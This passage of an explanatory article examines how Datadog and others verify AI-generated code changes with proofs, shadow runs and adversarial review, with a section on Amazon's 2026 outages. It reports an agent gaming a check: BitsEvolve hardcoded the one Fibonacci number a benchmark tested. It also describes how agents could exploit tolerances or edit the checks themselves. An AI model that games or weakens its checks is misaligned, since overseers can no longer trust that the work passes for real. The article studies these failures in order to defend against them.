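A formal proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tests. Here the proofs show, for example, that decoding a number can't overflow and that the code reads only valid memory. But they apply to the libraries that the new function calls, not to the function itself, so a function that decoded every message correctly and then added up the wrong measurements would pass this stage.

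The correctness of the totals therefore depends on the shadow evaluation. Unicron divides incoming messages into two sets and gives BitsEvolve only one. It runs each candidate on the other set and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the output. If the hash differs from that of the current function's output, Unicron rejects the candidate, however fast it is. This is stricter than most shadow runs because Unicron makes no exceptions for noise or intended differences.

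Chen and Nalla tested the system on a workload with 100 queries, each selecting a different service by name. The old function compared every measurement with all 100 filters. After Claude Opus 4.6 had written three generations of variants, the new function built a lookup table once and then found the right filter in a single step. Throughput rose from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second, a gain of 270%. Specialisation alone raised throughput by 44.5%, and the model's changes raised that result by a further 155%. On a second workload, the gain was 541%.

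The baseline in both cases was a general function that has to work for every customer, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The team had also scaled Unicron down to measure it under load, so the figures don't show how much Datadog would save across the whole service.

Chen and Nalla don't report how many candidates each stage rejected, including how many compiled and looked fast but then failed the shadow evaluation, which would show how much that stage contributes. Their only count comes from an early run in which all 30 attempts failed to compile. In files above about 16 KB, the model tended to leave brackets unclosed or cut functions short, and the team solved this by moving the tests into separate files.

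Unicron doesn't use an adversarial agent, so it shows what a shadow run can do alongside partial proofs, not what the two checks can do together. An adversary could still be useful here. Suppose a new function mishandles messages with two service names, which make up one in 100,000 messages. If Unicron held back 10,000 messages (an invented number), the shadow evaluation would have about a 10% chance of including one. After release, at 26,263 messages a second, the fault would occur about 945 times an hour. An adversary could write such a message in its first few attempts.

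### Why this task suits automation

The current function supplies an exact reference answer for any message, and the new one is supposed to differ only in speed. The new function runs in a sandbox that keeps it away from the server's memory and operating system unless Datadog allows access, so a bad candidate can do little besides return wrong totals. The server can easily reverse a swap by selecting the old function again for the next batch. However, this would not correct wrong totals that the new function had already sent on, and Chen and Nalla don't describe an automatic way to detect them after the swap.

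They argue that full autonomy is possible because a machine can check every property they care about. That claim seems too strong, since the proofs leave out the new function and the shadow evaluation covers only a sample of messages, but few other changes come as close to full autonomy.

In *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, Menon, Kulkarni and Nalla used BitsEvolve to speed up two of Datadog's AI models by rewriting their code for graphics processors. Rearranging calculations often changes the decimals slightly, so the test accepts any result within a set tolerance. Someone has to choose that tolerance, and the language model writing the code can exploit it by making calculations less precise. Menon and colleagues instructed the language model not to lower the precision of certain calculations.

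One of the two models forecasts time series, and its faster version was already answering requests in production. The other searches customers' data for sensitive information, and its team was still working on an evaluation of the whole system before making the faster version the default. A tiny numerical difference hardly matters to most results, but it could change whether a borderline string is classified as a card number.

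### Optimising against the check

An agent that repeatedly tries to pass a check may find a way to pass it without doing what its developers wanted. *From hand-tuned Go to self-optimizing code*, by Miretskiy, Nalla and colleagues, describes an early experiment in which BitsEvolve had to speed up a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. The benchmark tested only the 42nd number, so BitsEvolve wrote that number into the code and left the slow calculation in place for all the others. The flaw was in how the benchmark measured speed, and comparing the new function with the old one would not have revealed it, because the new function still gave correct answers.

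Unicron's held-back messages prevent the equivalent trick of storing the expected output, but they offer less protection if many candidates face the same messages. If each wrong candidate independently has a 1% chance of producing the right output on all of them, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 63%. A wrong candidate that passes may also look like the best one, because code that skips a necessary step is often faster. Testing the winner once more on fresh messages would help.

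A similar problem arises when an adversarial reviewer gives its failing cases to the agent that wrote the code. If the reviewer reports that splitting 100 cents among 3 people produces shares that add up to 99, the agent could add a special rule for only that case. The reviewer can guard against this by withholding some failing cases or by checking the repaired function with new random totals.

The agent could also change the check. Ahmed and Bejda's *Why AI code optimization needs production-grounded benchmarks* describes how DODO, a newer Datadog system, prevents this. One agent writes a benchmark from samples of real function calls and adjusts it until its use of processor time is at least 98% similar to production's. DODO then freezes the benchmark. A second agent can read and run it but can edit only the service's code.

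Keeping the benchmark fixed helps only if it is realistic. Miretskiy and colleagues had earlier declined to merge a valid BitsEvolve version of MergeTags, a function that combines two lists, because they didn't trust the benchmark on which it appeared faster. In Ahmed and Bejda's later tests, an optimised MergeTags ran 4% faster on a benchmark based on production data. Another function gained 22% from a shortcut that relied on about a quarter of real inputs containing capital letters.

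Correctness checks need the same separation. Unicron's proofs sit in the same files as the code they cover, which keeps the two consistent, but an agent with free access to edit those files could also weaken what the proofs require. In the online shop, an agent whose change produced wrong delivery fees could add a rule that makes the shadow run ignore delivery fees.

A simple safeguard is to test the candidate version with the parent version's checks. If a change has to delete a test, ignore a new difference or raise an error limit, a person responsible for that check can approve that edit separately. These edits are usually short, so reading them takes far less time than reading all the code.

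### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose 100 faulty changes go through both adversarial review and a shadow run. Review catches 20 and the shadow run catches 40. (All the numbers in this part are invented.) Adding these figures counts any fault that both checks catch twice, so the number missed is:

missed = 100 − 20 − 40 + caught by both

The result depends on how much the catches overlap:

| Overlap | Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Missed |
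|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| As expected if the checks are independent | 8 | 52 | 48 |
| Complete | 20 | 40 | 60 |

If the checks are independent, the shadow run catches 40% of the 20 faults that review catches, just as it catches 40% of all faults. If the overlap is complete, the shadow run catches every fault that review catches, so the team could drop review without letting more faults through. Each check's recall is the same in every row, so a team can't tell from the two recall figures which row describes its own checks.

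Adversarial review and shadow runs find some of the same faults, even though one invents inputs and the other takes them from users, because some faults are so obvious that almost any check finds them. In the experiment with simulated robots, the shadow stage made many detections but stopped few faulty upgrades that the other stages would have let through.

To measure the overlap between the two checks, a team has to run both on the same faulty changes. Normally it can't, because developers fix what the reviewer finds before the shadow run starts. The team could instead replay old changes that caused incidents and run both checks on each one, even if the first check flags it.

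A team can also use the overlap to estimate its total number of faulty changes. If review finds 20 and the shadow run finds 40, including 8 of the same ones, the shadow run seems to catch 40% of faulty changes, which puts the total at about 100. This works only if the checks are independent. If the true total is 100 but both checks tend to catch the obvious faults and share 16 catches, the same calculation gives only 50.

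Whether people can stop reading changes depends on the same kind of count. Suppose the two checks miss 48 faults and human reviewers would catch 12 of those. Ending human review would then increase the number of faults that get through from 36 to 48, a third more. If the reviewers caught only faults that the automated checks also find, ending human review would let no more faults through. Datadog's accounts of Unicron, Helix and redis-rust, its replacement for Redis, don't include this comparison.

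Using both checks also produces more false alarms than using one. Suppose the 100 faulty changes come with 900 sound ones, and each check wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, or 90. If these errors are independent, 9 sound changes are flagged by both checks and 171 by at least one. Since the checks also catch 52 faulty changes, 23% of the changes they flag are faulty. At 15 minutes per change, reading the false alarms would take about 43 hours, compared with 250 hours to read all 1,000 changes.

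The team could save time by reviewing only the changes that both checks flag. It would then review 8 faulty changes and 9 sound ones, which doubles precision to 47%, but it would miss 92 of the 100 faults. Ideally, the two checks would find different faults and raise their false alarms on the same changes.

### Datadog's case for reading less

Keles and colleagues argue that the time needed to read every change in detail was better spent improving the automated checks. Unlike a reviewer's comment, which improves one change, a new invariant also applies to every later change. They also write that Helix could not have been built with code review as the main check, because the agents produced new versions too quickly.

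They think people should still review code, but mostly by reading the results of the checks, such as which invariants held and how many simulated runs the code passed. They compare this to bridge builders, who stopped inspecting every rivet once they had load tests. They would let agents do more wherever a machine can verify the result and keep a person involved elsewhere.

The argument about invariants is convincing for faults that someone has thought of and can describe precisely. It is less convincing for other faults, because incomplete invariants can give false confidence, as Keles and colleagues concede. Someone who reads the code may notice a rule that no check covers. But a reviewer who approves most changes without comment may not, so it is fairer to compare the checks with the hurried review that companies actually have.

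Others want a person to remain responsible for AI-written code. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, John Callery-Coyne, a co-founder of ReflexAI, recommends this along with strong automated tests and monitoring. Spiros Xanthos, who heads Resolve AI, adds that much of what a model needs to know lies outside the code, in how the live system interacts with databases and other services, which experienced developers learn over years. This supports both keeping those developers involved and using shadow runs, which can reveal some of those interactions.

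### Amazon's outages in early 2026

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that one of them kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The later of two versions the newspaper viewed no longer contained that reference.

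The Financial Times reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Amazon denied that it required this.

Amazon published its own account to correct the reporting, stating that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to user error, says its systems let the error have a wider impact than it should have, and considers the cause unrelated to AI. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocks this distinction between bad code and bad advice.

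If Amazon is right, the outages aren't examples of faulty AI-written code getting past review. But an engineer who types in a change on an AI tool's advice can introduce the same fault as an agent that writes the change directly. Amazon's count covers only the recent incidents, while the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months, so the two statements don't directly contradict each other.

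Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" after outages, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents. The reset covers about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers must have two people review each change, document it in an approval tool and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. The systems include ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

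Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. That denial and the reported reset can both be true if the reset applies to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called the "controlled friction" temporary and promised to invest in longer-term safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

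NDTV gives figures for two of the outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed, so this was presumably the outage involving the outdated wiki. On 5 March, a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process led to 6.3 million lost orders, more than 50 times as many.

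A shadow run that compared delivery times might have caught the first fault, but the reports don't include details of what the engineer changed. The second outage supports enforcing the process more than adding reviewers, because neither a second reviewer, an adversarial agent nor a shadow run can help with a change that skips review.

Amazon's cloud division had a similar dispute a few weeks earlier. The Financial Times reported that the company's AI coding tools had caused at least two cloud outages. According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption in December 2025, which it blamed on human error in setting access controls, and called the claim of a second outage entirely false. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, according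 to The Stack. An agent with such access can change a live system directly, so checks on proposed code changes don't stop it.

### What a person decides for each kind of change

Unicron's function and Amazon's checkout are at opposite ends of a range. The table compares five kinds of change, starting with a *pure function*, which always gives the same result for the same input and has no side effects.

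| Kind of change | What adversarial review can do | What a shadow run can do | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure function, such as splitting a bill | Compare old and new code on invented inputs | Compare results on real inputs | Whether results must match exactly |
| Query path, such as a delivery quote | Try odd queries and requests for other customers' data | Compare replies, with read-only access | Which differences customers can accept |
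| Database migration | Interrupt it, run it twice, include unusual records | Compare what the old and new databases return | What to do with records that don't fit, and when to delete the old data |
| Payment | Simulate lost confirmations and repeated clicks | Compare the amounts, with charges blocked | What to do when a payment's status is unclear |
| New feature | Test it against the written requirements | Look for unintended changes to existing behaviour | What the feature should do |

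For a pure function with a trusted older version, a person can set the rules once and let later changes through automatically, as Datadog does with Unicron. Query paths can come close to this if a refactoring produces no differences over a long and varied run. If there are differences, someone has to look at them, but that can mean comparing outputs instead of reading the whole change, as on Datadog's shadowing platform.

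A database migration is harder to undo. Suppose the shop replaces its first-name and last-name fields with one full-name field. An adversarial reviewer can test the conversion with customers who have only one name, and a shadow run can check that both databases produce the same address labels. But once the shop deletes the old fields, it can't reliably split "Ana María López" into first and last names again. A person should decide when to delete the old fields, and keeping them for a few months gives faults time to appear.

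With payments, the correct behaviour is partly a business decision. If a confirmation gets lost and the payment provider can't immediately tell the shop whether the charge went through, the shop can try again and risk charging the customer twice, send the goods and risk never being paid, or hold the order and annoy the customer. Neither check can make that choice. Once someone has made it, an adversarial reviewer can test the rule with hundreds of failed connections. The first real charges still need a small canary release that a person watches closely, because a refund doesn't fully undo a wrong charge.

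For a new feature, the shadow run has no earlier output to compare with, and the adversarial reviewer depends on the requirements. Suppose the shop offers to order shoes from another warehouse when its own has run out. The agent might implement this as specified and still charge customers for returning shoes to a warehouse abroad, because nobody specified who pays. A person could notice this by reading the code, but would probably notice it sooner by trying the feature as a customer or by working through a few example orders before the agent starts.
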